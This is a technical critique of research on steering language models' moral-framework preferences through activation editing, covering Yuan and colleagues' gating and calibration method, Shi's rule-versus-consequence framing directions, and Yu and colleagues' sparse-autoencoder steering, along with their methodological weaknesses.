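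Yuan and colleagues link the result to Vicuna's utilitarian and deontological representations, which are harder to separate, and leave the underlying causes to future work. The sign problem in the toy layer could also explain it. If Vicuna's shared heads were on balance suppressing its deontological units, then silencing those heads would strengthen the units it was supposed to weaken. Recording the gated units' activations before and after the edit would test this.

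They also tested Llama on 200 dilemmas from DailyDilemmas, where the unedited model leaned slightly toward deontology, with an average U_op of 42.7%. The average rose to 67.9% in the utilitarian setting and fell to 5.8% in the deontological one. They then replaced deontology with justice, using the justice questions in ETHICS to locate new branch points. The utilitarian share on AITA rose from 62.1% to 85.5% in the utilitarian setting and fell to 37.6% in the justice setting. So the method works in Llama with another dataset and another pair of frameworks, although the push toward justice was much weaker than the push toward deontology.

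### How local the edit is

Yuan and colleagues describe their branch points as minimal, but their overlap rule excludes almost no layers because they set τ to 1 in all three models. J equals 1 only when the two sets are identical, so any layer qualifies if it has at least one shared head and at least one unit that belongs to only one framework. The cut-off for heads alone therefore determines which layers are selected.

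Their lists of shared heads show how far the edit reaches. The table gives totals from those lists and the average share of units that each setting gates per layer.

| Model | Layers edited (of 32) | Shared heads (of 1,024) | Units gated, utilitarian setting | Units gated, deontological setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 25 | 228 | 20.5% | 20.7% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 24 | 268 | 17.9% | 25.7% |
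| Yi-1.5-6B-Chat | 17 | 257 | 14.9% | 15.0% |

In Llama, the edit applies to every layer from 7 to 31, the last layer (counting from 0). The shared heads are concentrated in the middle of the network, and in layer 15, 23 of the 32 heads are shared. For the gated units in that layer, the edit removes most of what attention has just added.

Yuan and colleagues argue that they gate only a small subset of units, which fits their aim of a localized edit. Whether 15 to 26% of a layer is small is partly subjective, but gating that share across most of the network is hard to describe as editing a few decision points. The edit looks more selective when measured by connections, because it blocks only the links from shared heads to gated units, roughly 4 to 7% of all links between heads and units in the same layer. It is fair to call this selective, but calling it minimal would require a search for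 the smallest set of links that still produces the effect.

Liga and colleagues removed their ten heads and measured the effect on 400 ETHICS scenarios. The difference in the models' answers between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios shrank by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% when ten random heads were removed. A small set of heads can therefore have a large effect on moral answers if the right heads are chosen. However, they studied verdicts, not how to switch between frameworks.

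Yuan and colleagues report no test with random heads or random units. The two settings partly make up for this by acting as controls for each other. Both silence the same heads in the same layers, and in Llama they gate almost equal numbers of units, yet the utilitarian share is 83.5% in one and 19.6% in the other. The choice of units must therefore matter a great deal. The results don't show whether the choice of heads matters, because silencing 228 random heads for the same units might work just as well.

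### Whether the pathways split

The two sets of units differ about as much as two unrelated sets would. If 30.6% and 30.3% of a layer's units were picked independently at random, about 9.3% would be in both sets. In Llama the actual overlap is about 9.9%. The expected and actual overlaps are 11.5% and 12.3% in Vicuna, and 3.3% and 3.2% in Yi. So the two framework names behave almost like two arbitrary words, and the split that the method finds in every layer follows mostly from how it chooses units. Repeating the procedure with two words unrelated to ethics would help check this. It would probably find branch points in the same layers, because the heads would be the same and the two sets of units would again differ. If gating those units left the framework scores unchanged, that would at least show that the effect depends on the units tied to the framework names.

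*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* also suggests that the frameworks are less cleanly separated. It reports that in 13 open-weight models each moral system has its own direction, but that these directions can causally substitute for one another within a shared subspace.

All of this weakens the explanation for the Llama and Yi results, but not the results themselves, in which gating moved the scores strongly in both directions. The experiments show that the connections from these heads to these units affect which framework the model names, but not that the model chooses between theories at a particular point.

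### The models tested

The binary results come from three chat models from 2023 and 2024, each with 6 to 7 billion parameters. Yuan and colleagues say all three use standard multi-head attention, in which every head computes its own keys and values (the vectors it uses to match earlier positions and copy information from them). One next step they name is grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. They suggest it may require probing and gating whole groups of heads.

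One of their three models, Yi, already shares keys and values between heads. According to the developer's technical report, *Yi* (2024), the 6-billion-parameter model has 32 query heads but only 4 key-value heads, so eight query heads share each set of keys and values. The configuration file published by fakezeta, *Yi-1.5-6B-Chat-ov-int8 / config.json*, lists the same numbers for the chat model they tested. The method can still handle the heads one by one, because each has its own query and output. Yi had the widest gap between the two settings, at 73 points. This is mildly encouraging for newer models that share keys and values, although Yi is only one small model.

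The sample of three models is also less varied than it appears, because Vicuna-7B-v1.5 is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. Of the 228 shared heads in Llama, 184 are also shared heads in Vicuna, about three times as many as expected by chance. The probes evidently detect something that survives fine-tuning. Yet gating the deontological units raised the utilitarian share by 21 points in Llama and lowered it by 20 in Vicuna, so the locations of the shared heads were not enough to predict the direction of the edit's effect.

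## Setting the balance between frameworks: the calibration method and its results

Gating has only two settings, and neither takes Llama all the way to one framework. To allow intermediate preference weights, such as 70% for one framework, Yuan and colleagues add a second method that uses data from gating. They run the model on the same dilemmas in both settings, record the residual stream, and use the recordings to compute two directions for each branch-point layer. When the model answers a new dilemma, they use a formula to shift the stream at those layers by an amount that depends on the requested weight.

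As they describe it, Llama and Yi answer the new dilemma with the gates off, so the edit applies to the whole stream, and in Llama it does so at 25 of the 32 layers. The calibrated method is therefore less localized than the gating it builds on.

### Common Spatial Patterns

The recordings come from 14,167 AITA dilemmas outside the test set. At each branch-point layer, Yuan and colleagues take the stream after the feed-forward network and average it over all the tokens the model generates, including the framework's name. This gives one vector per layer for each dilemma and setting.

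The calibration method finds the directions using Common Spatial Patterns, a technique borrowed from the analysis of the brain's electrical activity. In brain recordings, the technique finds combinations of electrodes whose signal varies strongly during one task and weakly during another. Here, the two gated settings take the place of the tasks, and the variation is from one dilemma to the next.

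They first subtract each setting's own average from its vectors and compute two covariance matrices, S_U for the utilitarian setting and S_D for the deontological one. For any direction w of length one, wᵀS_U w is the variance of the utilitarian recordings along w. Covariances of such long vectors are noisy, so they use a shrinkage estimator, which pulls the matrix toward a simpler one. They then look for the w that maximizes

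(wᵀS_U w) / (wᵀS_D w)

and call it u. The direction with the smallest ratio is d.

For example, a stream might have two entries that vary independently. Across dilemmas, the first has variance 4 in the utilitarian setting and 1 in the deontological setting, and the second has variance 1 in the utilitarian setting and 2 in the deontological setting. The ratio of utilitarian to deontological variance is 4 along (1, 0), 0.5 along (0, 1), and between those values along every other direction. So u, the direction with the highest ratio, is (1, 0), and d, the direction with the lowest, is (0, 1).

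With thousands of entries that vary together, the search becomes a generalized eigenvalue problem,

S_U w = λ S_D w

where λ is the ratio along w. The standard way to solve it is to factor S_D into LLᵀ, with L lower triangular, and substitute v = Lᵀw. (In practice they add a small multiple of the identity matrix to S_D first, for numerical stability.) This gives an ordinary eigenvalue problem,

L⁻¹ S_U L⁻ᵀ v = λv

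and w = L⁻ᵀv recovers the direction, which they scale to length one. The substitution is called whitening because it makes the deontological variance equal in all directions, so that only the utilitarian variance is left to compare.

The paper prints the transposes the other way round, as L⁻ᵀ S_U L⁻¹ with w = L⁻¹v. That would be right for S_D = LᵀL, but not for the factorization it states. The error is clear when the two covariance matrices are equal. Every direction should then have a ratio of 1, and the standard form gives the identity matrix. The printed form does not, unless L is diagonal, so it would show differences between two identical sets of recordings. This may be only a notation error, but if the code has it too, u and d are not the directions with the largest and smallest ratios.

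### What the directions leave out

An ordinary steering vector is the difference between the two settings' averages, and subtracting each setting's average removes that difference. Suppose a third entry of the stream is always close to 5 in the utilitarian setting and close to −5 in the deontological one, with the same small variance in both. This entry is enough to distinguish the settings perfectly, but the ratio of its variances is 1, so Common Spatial Patterns does not select it.

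This is a strange choice for steering. In brain recordings, the variance of a signal is its power, which changes between tasks. In a language model, a large variance along u means only that u·h varies widely between dilemmas. The next step treats a high value of u·h as "more utilitarian", but it is not obvious why it should mean that. Yuan and colleagues report that the two sets of recordings overlap substantially in a standard two-dimensional plot but separate clearly when projected onto u and d. The averages of the two sets may therefore also differ along these directions, although the method does not require this.

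Maximizing the ratio also leaves the sign of w undetermined, because w and −w give the same variance. This doesn't matter in brain-signal analysis, which uses only the variance, but the next step here uses the projection u·h itself, and reversing u reverses its meaning. Yuan and colleagues give no rule for choosing the sign in the text or appendix. Their code presumably contains one, since Llama has 25 pairs of directions and they are unlikely to have all come out right by luck. An obvious rule would be to point u toward the average of the utilitarian recordings, which would bring back the discarded averages.

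### Dual Logit Calibration

The second step, Dual Logit Calibration, treats the two projections as if they were scores for two competing answers. For a stream vector h,

s_U = k(u·h) and s_D = k(d·h)

where k is a positive scale, set to 1 in all three models. The edit Δh should make the softmax of the new scores equal to the requested weights α_U and α_D. In a softmax over two scores, the ratio of the shares is the exponential of the difference between the scores, so the requirement is

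s_D − s_U = log(α_D/α_U)

With a = d − u, this becomes

k a·(h + Δh) = log(α_D/α_U)

Many edits satisfy this equation. Any part of Δh at right angles to a makes the edit longer without changing a·Δh, so the shortest solution lies along a:

Δh = [(1/k) log(α_D/α_U) − a·h] a / ‖a‖²

For example, let u = (1, 0), d = (0, 1), h = (2, 1) and k = 1, and request α_U = 0.3. Then a = (−1, 1), a·h = −1 and ‖a‖² = 2. The target is log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, so the bracket is 0.85 + 1 = 1.85 and

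Δh ≈ (−0.92, 0.92)

The edited vector is about (1.08, 1.92). Its softmax is 0.3 for u and 0.7 for d, as requested. Before the edit it was 0.73 and 0.27.

The same example shows why the sign matters. With −u in place of u, a becomes (1, 1) and the edit becomes about (−1.08, −1.08). Both entries fall by the same amount, so the softmax along the correct directions stays at 0.73, although the user asked for 0.3. If both signs were wrong, a would be reversed, and a request for more deontology would produce less of it.

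The edit moves the stream only along the single line a, although Yuan and colleagues describe it as a move within the plane of u and d. It replaces whatever the stream already had along that line with a fixed amount, set by the weight the user gives. The size of the push therefore depends on that weight and on where the stream starts, whereas an ordinary steering vector fixes the size in advance.

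### From the layer to the output

The formula guarantees a projection inside one layer, but not its effect on the words the model writes. Later layers can amplify the change or make no use of it, so experiments are needed to tell whether a softmax of 0.3 at layer 17 leads to a score of 0.3 in the output.

One reason to expect trouble is that the range of targets for a·h may be poorly matched to its usual size. Between requests of 0.1 and 0.9, the target only runs from about 2.2 to −2.2. If a·h in the unedited model is 40, a request for 0.3 changes it by −39.2 and a request for 0.7 by −40.8. Nearly all of the edit then goes to removing the original value, and the user's preference determines only a small part of it. If a·h usually lies within 0.5 of zero, the same requests produce changes that are large relative to its usual size. Yuan and colleagues report neither the typical size of a·h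 nor the size of the edit relative to the stream, so the strength of the edit is unknown.

The logarithm is infinite at α_U = 0, so the method adds a small constant ε to both weights. The target at α_U = 0 is then 6.9 with ε = 0.001 and 13.8 with ε = 0.000001, compared with 2.2 at α_U = 0.1. The paper doesn't give the value of ε, so a reader can't tell how much harder the method pushes the model at 0 and 1 than at the neighbouring weights.

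Every dilemma also ends up with the same value of a·h, whatever its starting value. In the toy example, a second dilemma with h = (0, 2) starts at a utilitarian share of 0.12. A request for 0.3 pushes it toward utilitarianism, to about (0.58, 1.42), while the same request pushed the first dilemma away from utilitarianism. Both finish at a difference of 0.85. If the model distinguished a case about broken promises from one about harm along this axis, the edit erases that distinction along the axis at every edited layer and for every token generated. The model can still respond to the difference through other directions, and the results suggest that it does.

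### Results on 495 dilemmas

Yuan and colleagues tested eleven preference weights on the 495 AITA dilemmas they had used for gating. The table gives the average utilitarian score U_op in percent, computed from the deviations they report.

| Requested utilitarian weight | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | Yi-1.5-6B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.8 | 99.9 | 86.1 |
| 90 | 94.3 | 99.7 | 83.5 |
| 80 | 82.7 | 93.7 | 78.0 |
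| 70 | 72.3 | 76.7 | 74.9 |
| 60 | 62.1 | 57.4 | 72.3 |
| 50 | 51.1 | 51.6 | 70.0 |
| 40 | 40.7 | 41.7 | 42.1 |
| 30 | 28.9 | 31.6 | 17.0 |
| 20 | 16.8 | 15.7 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 0.3 | 10.8 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 7.3 |

The requested and measured figures differ by an average of 2.2 percentage points for Llama, 4.7 for Vicuna and 8.6 for Yi. The Llama result is impressive because, with 495 dilemmas, sampling error alone could account for a deviation of about two points.

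Vicuna is accurate for mid-range requests but overshoots toward both ends, so requests for 0.9 and 1 give nearly the same result. Yi behaves more like a switch, since halving the request from 1 to 0.5 lowers its score by only 16 points, while lowering it further to 0.3 takes off another 53.

With the formula alone, Vicuna could not reliably distinguish requested weights above 0.5 from those below it. Yuan and colleagues therefore turn the gates back on for this model, using the utilitarian setting for weights above 0.5 and the deontological setting otherwise, and then apply the formula as well. They say that this improves calibration substantially and leave the cause for future work. The improvement at the upper end is odd, because the utilitarian setting on its own lowered Vicuna's utilitarian share. But the two settings still gave very different shares, and that difference may be enough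 for the formula to work.

### Averages and single dilemmas

A model can average 50% by scoring 0.5 on every dilemma, or by scoring 1 on half of them and 0 on the other half. The method's stated aim is to minimize the distance between the requested score and the actual score for each response. For a request of 50%, that distance is always zero for the first model and always 0.5 for the second. The errors above compare the request only with the average over dilemmas, so they would be zero for both models.

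Yuan and colleagues' description of the spread suggests that the real models are closer to the second. At a requested weight of 0.2, the median score was near zero although Llama's average was 17%, so most dilemmas must have scored almost 0 and a minority much higher. They also mention frequent scores close to 1 at the upper end.

How often the models named each framework suggests the same, if they always write their most probable token. They probably do in this test, because the paper uses a random seed only for shuffling labels and splitting data, and mentions sampling only for a separate experiment. Averaged over the eleven weights, the share of responses that named utilitarianism was within about one point of the average score in all three models. At a weight of 0.7, then, Llama named utilitarianism for roughly 72% of the dilemmas and deontology for the rest. If it had scored exactly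 0.7 on every dilemma, it would have named utilitarianism in every response.

They also check whether each dilemma's score rises with the weight. The rank correlation between weight and score, averaged over dilemmas, is 0.966 in Llama and 0.928 in Vicuna. Raising the weight by one step lowered the score in 0.6% of cases in Llama and 3.5% in Vicuna. With ten steps per dilemma, that is about one reversal per 17 dilemmas in Llama and one per 3 in Vicuna. These results are good evidence that raising the weight moves the scores of individual dilemmas in the right direction. But a dilemma whose score stays near 0 up to a weight of 0.4 and near 1 after that can also have a perfect rank correlation, so the measure is weak evidence of calibration.

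How much this matters depends on the use. A researcher simulating a population in which 70% of people reason as utilitarians may want only the average. Someone who wants an assistant to give consequences somewhat more weight than duties needs a balance within each answer. The test can't show such a balance because it leaves out responses that weigh both frameworks.

### Comparison with a prompt

The baseline prompt, which gives each framework a percentage, works better than the edits at the extremes. At weights of 1 and 0, it produced utilitarian scores of 99.97% and 0.00% in Llama, and 99.91% and 0.00% in Vicuna. Gating alone stayed at least 15 percentage points from each extreme in both models. A user who wants the model to use only one framework therefore has no reason to edit its internal representations.

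The prompt fails to set the balance accurately between the extremes. In Llama, a request for 0.7 gave 91% and a request for 0.4 gave 10%. The prompt's average error over the eleven weights is 15.1 points in Llama and 17.4 in Vicuna, where a request for 0.4 gave 75%. In the figures Yuan and colleagues report, Llama is too sensitive to the prompt around the middle and changes little toward the ends, although they describe it as largely insensitive, with little separation between weights.

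The prompt instructs the model to favour the higher percentage in close cases, and the format lets it name only one framework, so going by the higher percentage is a reasonable reading of the instructions. The paper doesn't include a prompt that asks the model to pick a framework at random with the given probabilities, or to discuss both in proportion, which would be a fairer comparison.

An even simpler way to get an average of 0.7 is to send the "100% utilitarian" prompt for a random 70% of the dilemmas and the "0%" prompt for the rest. In Llama the expected average would be 69.98%, closer to the target than any result from editing. A small error in the average therefore doesn't by itself justify access to the model's internals. Editing might have the advantage that the content of each dilemma, rather than chance, determines which framework the model applies. Showing that this is useful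 would require checking whether the dilemmas that still get deontological answers at 0.7 are the ones where duties matter most.

### Which parts of the method matter

Two other baselines also edit activations, and both use Dual Logit Calibration. One, adapted from work on political perspectives, edits only the outputs of the attention heads whose probes best predict the ETHICS labels, and takes its directions from those probes' weights. The other, adapted from work on personality traits, edits the residual stream at a single layer. It also uses Common Spatial Patterns, but applies it to activations recorded from prompts that name a framework. The table gives each method's average error in percentage points.

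| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Vicuna-7B-v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| Percentages in the prompt | 15.1 | 17.4 |
| Best-predicting heads | 10.7 | 16.0 |
| Single layer, prompted recordings | 9.7 | 16.3 |

All three editing methods solve the same equation, so differences in how closely the output matches the request come from the directions they use and where they make the edit.

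Two issues make the comparison less reliable than it appears. The paper mentions the extra gating step for Vicuna only in connection with its own method, so the baselines may not have used it. The single-layer baseline's errors, 9.69 and 16.34, also match to two decimals those the paper reports for the 100 dilemmas used to choose the layer. Either the paper attached these figures to the wrong set, or the table's row for this baseline does not come from the full 495 dilemmas.

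Yuan and colleagues also changed one part of their method at a time. In Llama, editing only layer 17, the best single layer, raised the error from 2.2 to 10.3 points. Editing the output of the feed-forward network instead of the stream raised it to 15.9. Replacing the gated recordings with recordings from prompts that name a framework raised it the most, to 38.7. With directions from those recordings, requesting a utilitarian score of 0 still produced a score of 50%.

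The last result is the best evidence that gating contributes something to the calibrated method. With prompted recordings, editing all 25 layers instead of one raised the error from 9.7 points to 38.7. Editing more layers helped only with the gated recordings, and the paper doesn't explain why.

They then kept the gated recordings and replaced Common Spatial Patterns with two other ways of finding directions. Contrastive principal component analysis also looks for directions with high variance in one set and low variance in the other, but needs a parameter to set the contrast. With this method, Llama's utilitarian score stayed between 85% and 100% whatever the request. Partial least squares discriminant analysis looks for directions that vary with the class label, so it does use the difference between averages. With it, Llama's utilitarian score rose from 0.3% at a weight of 0 to 42% at 0.2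 and 96% at 0.4, then stayed near 100%.

The partial least squares result looks more like a problem of scale than a poor direction. The score covers its whole range within too narrow a band of weights, and changing k and shifting the target together might spread it out. Yuan and colleagues list k = 1 for every model and report no search over other values. They also don't test the usual steering vector, the plain difference between the two averages, in their formula. Without that test, it is hard to say whether a technique that discards the averages is needed.

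### Other dilemmas and another pair of frameworks

Yuan and colleagues recomputed Llama's directions from a fresh set of 14,167 AITA dilemmas. The average calibration error rose only to 3.3 points, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of recordings.

The calibration method was less accurate on DailyDilemmas, which supplied 1,160 dilemmas for finding the directions and 200 for testing. As the requested weight fell from 1 to 0.5, the average score stayed within 3.5 points of it. Between 0.5 and 0.4, the score dropped from 53.5% to 22.7%, and it stayed too low until the requested weight reached 0. The score for utilitarianism and justice, tested on AITA, dropped further over the same interval, from 61.8% to 23.2%. The average error was 6.1 points on DailyDilemmas and 7.9 points for utilitarianism and justice.

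In the formula, the target for a·h changes by 0.41 both from 0.6 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.4, but on DailyDilemmas the first step moved the score by 10 points and the second by 31. The paper describes no switch below 0.5 that would explain the larger drop. The only switch of that kind is Vicuna's gating, which changes between 0.6 and 0.5. Yuan and colleagues call the results strong and consistent with the main test and don't comment on the drop. Users may therefore be unable to get a balance of about 40% on some kinds of dilemma, even with the best-calibrated model.

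Another test did not name the frameworks. Llama had to answer with a single letter, A for never violating individual rights or duties, or B for maximizing overall welfare even if this sometimes violates a right. It gave 495 answers at each weight. The share of B was 60.2% at a weight of 0.6 and 35.2% at 0.4, and the average error was 4.8 points. The answers were unanimous at 0.9 and 0.1.

Here the probabilities come from one question, so variation across dilemmas can't explain the intermediate values. The model split its probability between the letters A and B in about the requested proportion. This is the paper's best evidence that the edit can set a balance within a single response and that its effect isn't limited to two words. However, the test used only one abstract question, with no situation to reason about. The paper also doesn't mention swapping the letters, so part of the effect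 could be a preference for B over A.

### Costs to the rest of the model

An edit that fixes a projection at most layers and at every generated token could easily damage unrelated abilities. Yuan and colleagues tested all three models on GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), TriviaQA (factual questions) and translation between English and French in both directions. They report that performance largely holds across most weights but drops noticeably in Vicuna and Yi as the utilitarian weight approaches 0. They plot the scores but don't state the size of the drops in the text. Setting a strongly deontological preference in Vicuna or Yi will probably make the model worse at other tasks too.

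They also had GPT-4o rate 500 edited responses per model for coherence and fluency, on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama scored 4.88 for coherence and 4.98 for fluency, Vicuna 4.58 and 4.82, and Yi 4.08 and 4.50. All of these count as good on the scale they used. They report no ratings for unedited responses, so it is unclear whether the edit caused Yi's lower scores or Yi would have scored lower than the other models anyway.

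Most responses kept to the required format under calibrated control, but Yuan and colleagues report more failures for Vicuna at weights of 0 and 1 and for Yi at 0. They discard responses that break the format, so Vicuna's nearly exact match at 0 and 1 describes only the responses that kept to it.

The edit also slows the model down. The time per token rose from 2.35 to 3.58 milliseconds in Llama (52%), from 3.50 to 4.02 in Vicuna (15%) and from 2.10 to 2.91 in Yi (39%). Yuan and colleagues call this overhead slight. It is hardly noticeable in a one-sentence answer, but an operator serving many users would notice an increase as large as Llama's. Making the recordings the edit relies on also means running thousands of dilemmas through the model twice, though this only has to be done once for each model and pair of frameworks.

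## Other intervention experiments on moral judgement

Yuan and colleagues edit as many as 25 layers at once and mainly score which moral framework a response names. Most other experiments that edit a model's moral judgement add one vector to the residual stream at one layer and score a verdict or a rating. They also differ in how they set the strength of the edit.

### Dose as a share of the activation

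The coefficient α means little until one knows how large the activations are. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, used α = 60 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and α = 2 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and these were the same dose relative to each model's activations. If the steering vector has length one, the relative dose is

ρ = α / r

where r is the average length of the stream vector at the edited layer. In Qwen, r was about 430 at layer 10, so α = 60 gives ρ = 0.14. Shi attributes the large value of r to loading the model in a compressed 4-bit format. At full precision r would be about 50, and α = 7 would give the same ratio.

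The ratio indicates how far steering turns the stream vector. If the steering vector is at right angles to a stream vector of length 50, adding it with α = 7 turns the stream vector by about 8 degrees and lengthens it by only 1%.

Yu and colleagues also use this ratio in their steering experiments. They measured r at every layer on 10,000 web documents and gave all 14 models the same seven doses, from ρ = −0.20 to ρ = 0.20. A fixed α would be a weaker dose in later layers, because the stream vector gets longer with depth.

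The same dose can still have very different effects. Yu and colleagues found that moral scores rose by 0.13 per unit of ρ in the base version of Mistral-7B and by 2.62 in the instruction-tuned version. The ratio also compares the push with the stream's total length, not with how much the stream normally varies in that direction. If a stream of length 50 usually varies by 1 along v, α = 7 is 14% of the length but seven times the usual variation.

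Shi found that at α = 60, 94.2% of the entries in Qwen's stream stayed within three standard deviations of their unedited average, and takes this as confirmation that the edit keeps the activations within their normal range. But if the values were normally distributed, 99.7% would stay within three standard deviations, so about 10 of the 3,584 entries would fall outside, compared with the roughly 200 that did.

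### Rule-framed and consequence-framed questions

Shi asked the model whether actions were acceptable. Rule-framed questions first stated a norm, such as being careful around unfamiliar animals. Consequence-framed questions included an instruction to consider the outcomes and the effects on those involved. Shi crossed the two framings with the benchmark's label for the action, acceptable or unacceptable, to get four equal groups of 180 training questions. The scenarios came from ETHICS, Moral Stories and Social Chemistry 101.

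Shi avoids calling the framings deontological and utilitarian, because a model can distinguish two ways of asking a question without adopting a moral theory.

Shi trained one probe to detect the framing and another to detect the label, and used each probe's weights as a direction. At layer 10 of Qwen, a question's position along the framing direction correlated at 0.90 with its framing and 0.03 with its label. Its position along the label direction correlated at 0.86 with its label and 0.02 with its framing. The two positions were almost uncorrelated with each other, at 0.03, and the results for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were similar.

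Most of this follows from the design. The four groups are equal in size, so framing and label are uncorrelated, and accurate detectors for them will be nearly uncorrelated too. With detectors this accurate, the correlation could hardly have exceeded 0.3. The result does rule out a model with only one moral scale, since one number can't closely track two independent labels. But it only separates the wording of the question from the acceptability of the action, and it would be surprising if a capable model confused them.

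The steering results are less clear. Shi added the framing direction to Qwen's residual stream at layer 10, only at the last token of the prompt. The score is the log-odds of "acceptable", calculated as the log of the total probability of "acceptable" and "yes" minus the log of the total probability of "unacceptable" and "no". Each row of the table is an average over 60 test questions.

| Framing | Correct answer | Dose (ρ) | Change in log-odds |
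|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Acceptable | +0.14 | +2.03 |
| Rule | Unacceptable | +0.14 | +2.88 |
| Consequence | Acceptable | −0.14 | −0.64 |
| Consequence | Unacceptable | −0.14 | −1.38 |

A change of 2.03 multiplies the odds by about 7.6. If a model gives "acceptable" a 5% chance, this raises it to about 29%, a large increase that doesn't change the verdict.

The signs in the table match the sign of the dose, and Shi confirms that a positive dose raised the log-odds of "acceptable" in all four groups. So the direction that tracks the wording of the question, and barely tracks the label, affects the verdict. The label direction affected it less consistently. At the same dose, it raised the log-odds by 1.11 for rule-framed questions about acceptable actions but lowered them by 0.41 for consequence-framed ones. This is another case in which what a probe reads from a direction doesn't predict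 the effect of steering along it.

Shi's explanation is that human-feedback training taught the model to associate rules with permission. This only works if a positive dose pushes toward the rule framing, but elsewhere the paper states that a positive dose pushes toward the consequence framing. The paper's results also conflict with each other. In a sweep over layers 6 to 15, the same direction and dose at layer 10 lowered the log-odds for rule-framed questions by 1.08, but in the main results they rose by 2.03. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so even the sign of the effect on these questions is uncertain.

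Shi also compared the framing direction with random ones. At ρ = 0.09, steering along the framing direction changed the log-odds by an average of 1.72 in absolute value, while two random vectors of the same length changed them by 0.78 and 0.64. The framing direction clearly has a larger effect, but the random vectors still had about 40% of that effect, and two vectors are too few to show how much that figure varies. Rewriting the question from one framing to the other had about as large an effect as steering.

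### Accuracy, conflict pairs and new phrasings

Steering along the framing direction raised accuracy on the 240 test questions from 0.613 to 0.650 (147 to 156 correct answers). Most of the gain came from consequence-framed questions about acceptable actions, where correct answers rose from 11 to 19 out of 60. The unedited model called most of these actions unacceptable, so anything that made it more permissive would have raised its accuracy on these questions. The gain is therefore poor evidence that the model got better at reasoning from consequences.

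To test whether the edit simply makes the model more permissive, Shi wrote ten conflict pairs, each with two framings of one scenario that have opposite correct answers. In one pair, a doctor has a single dose of a rare drug for two patients, a 10-year-old child and a 70-year-old who was on the waiting list first. Giving the dose to the 70-year-old is acceptable in the framing where the first-come-first-served rule must be followed, but unacceptable in the framing that includes the fact that the child would gain about 60 more years of life.

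A positive dose changed three answers to the rule-framed questions, raising accuracy from 0.4 to 0.7. It changed none of the consequence-framed answers, so accuracy there stayed at 0.8. Shi argues that a general push toward "acceptable" would have changed answers in both groups.

This argument doesn't work, because the log-odds of "acceptable" rose by a similar amount in both groups (2.61 on average for the consequence-framed questions). Whether that changes an answer depends on where it starts. A push of 2.6 reverses an answer that starts at −1.5, moving it to 1.1, but an answer that starts at −5 only reaches −2.4. Shi suggests that the consequence-framed answers didn't change because the model was already confident in them, but that explanation is equally consistent with a general push. Also, with ten questions per group, the confidence interval for the 0.7 runs from about 0.35 to 0.91,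 which includes the starting value.

The conflict pairs belong to a set of 32 questions that Shi wrote by hand with new phrasings, half about moral matters and half about legal ones. The framing probe, which had been perfect on the benchmark test set, got only 19 of the 32 right (0.594). Guessing would do at least that well about one time in five. A simple keyword detector got 24 right (0.750). Two classifiers trained on word frequencies had also been perfect on the benchmark but scored at chance here, which suggests that the framing could be identified from the wording of the templates.

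When Shi held out one source at a time, the probe scored 0.90 or higher on three of the four but only 0.517 on the deontology questions from ETHICS, where both framings start with the same words. Shi's average of 0.967 excludes that source, and including it lowers the average to 0.854.

On neutral prompts, which don't tell the model how to think about the case, a question's position along the framing direction had no relation to whether the model reasoned from rules or from consequences (r = −0.056). Removing both directions from the stream also had almost no selective effect on the model's judgments. Shi therefore found a direction for how a question is posed, which affects the verdict but gives a user no obvious way to choose how the model reasons.

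### Sparse autoencoders

Yu and colleagues tried to isolate the morally relevant parts of their steering vectors with sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation vector into a small number of more interpretable pieces.

A single entry of the stream, or a single feed-forward unit, often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has entries, so concepts have to share them. A sparse autoencoder gives each concept the chance to have its own direction. It rewrites the stream vector h as

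h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

where each d is a learned direction, called a feature, each f is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose stream has 4,096 entries, the autoencoder has about 131,000 features, but only 64 may be active at any token. Training adjusts the features so that this small selection reproduces the original vector as closely as possible.

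For example, suppose a stream has two entries and three features, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1.2, 1.6) is 1.2 times the first feature plus 1.6 times the second, but it is also 2 times the third. If only one feature may be active, the autoencoder has to use the third. The hope is that a combination that keeps recurring in the data will get its own feature, and that this feature will correspond to something a person can name.

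Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 describe each feature based on the texts that activated it most, and people then checked the descriptions. The texts that activated the features closest to care included graphic accounts of extreme suffering. Some features match their moral foundation only loosely. One feature assigned to authority responds to polite, expert-style answers, and another to mentions of assistants and assistant job titles.

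### A whole foundation or ten of its features

For each foundation, Yu and colleagues collected about 200 one-sentence scenes, such as a teenager laughing at someone struggling with their groceries. They computed the whole-foundation vector by taking the average activation for these scenes and subtracting the average for scenes that break only a social convention. For the narrower edit, they added up the ten features most similar to that vector and scaled the sum to length one.

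The narrower edit still adds a single vector to the whole stream. It is narrower because it combines fewer concepts, but it doesn't change fewer components.

They added each vector at one layer, at the last token of the prompt. They scored the model with a questionnaire in which it rates statements on a five-point scale. The score is the expected rating, so a model that divides its probability equally between 4 and 5 scores 4.5. The model wrote no text, and the test did not measure how it would reason through a dilemma.

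They used a dose-response rule to choose the layer. At each layer, they fitted a straight line to the change in the steered foundation's score over the seven doses. Among the layers where the line sloped upward and explained at least 90% of the variation, they used the one with the steepest slope. They measured the slope per unit of α because measuring it per unit of ρ would have favoured later layers, where the stream is longer. For the whole-foundation vectors, at least one layer met the criteria in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation.

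The good linear fit mostly shows that the doses were small, since nearly any smooth response looks like a straight line over a small enough range. The rule then requires only one layer with an upward slope, and a random vector would probably have one too. Yu and colleagues also chose the layer using the same questionnaire scores that they report, which makes the slopes look steeper than they would on new questions. They report no steering with random vectors, so it is unclear how much of the effect depends on the vector's moral content.

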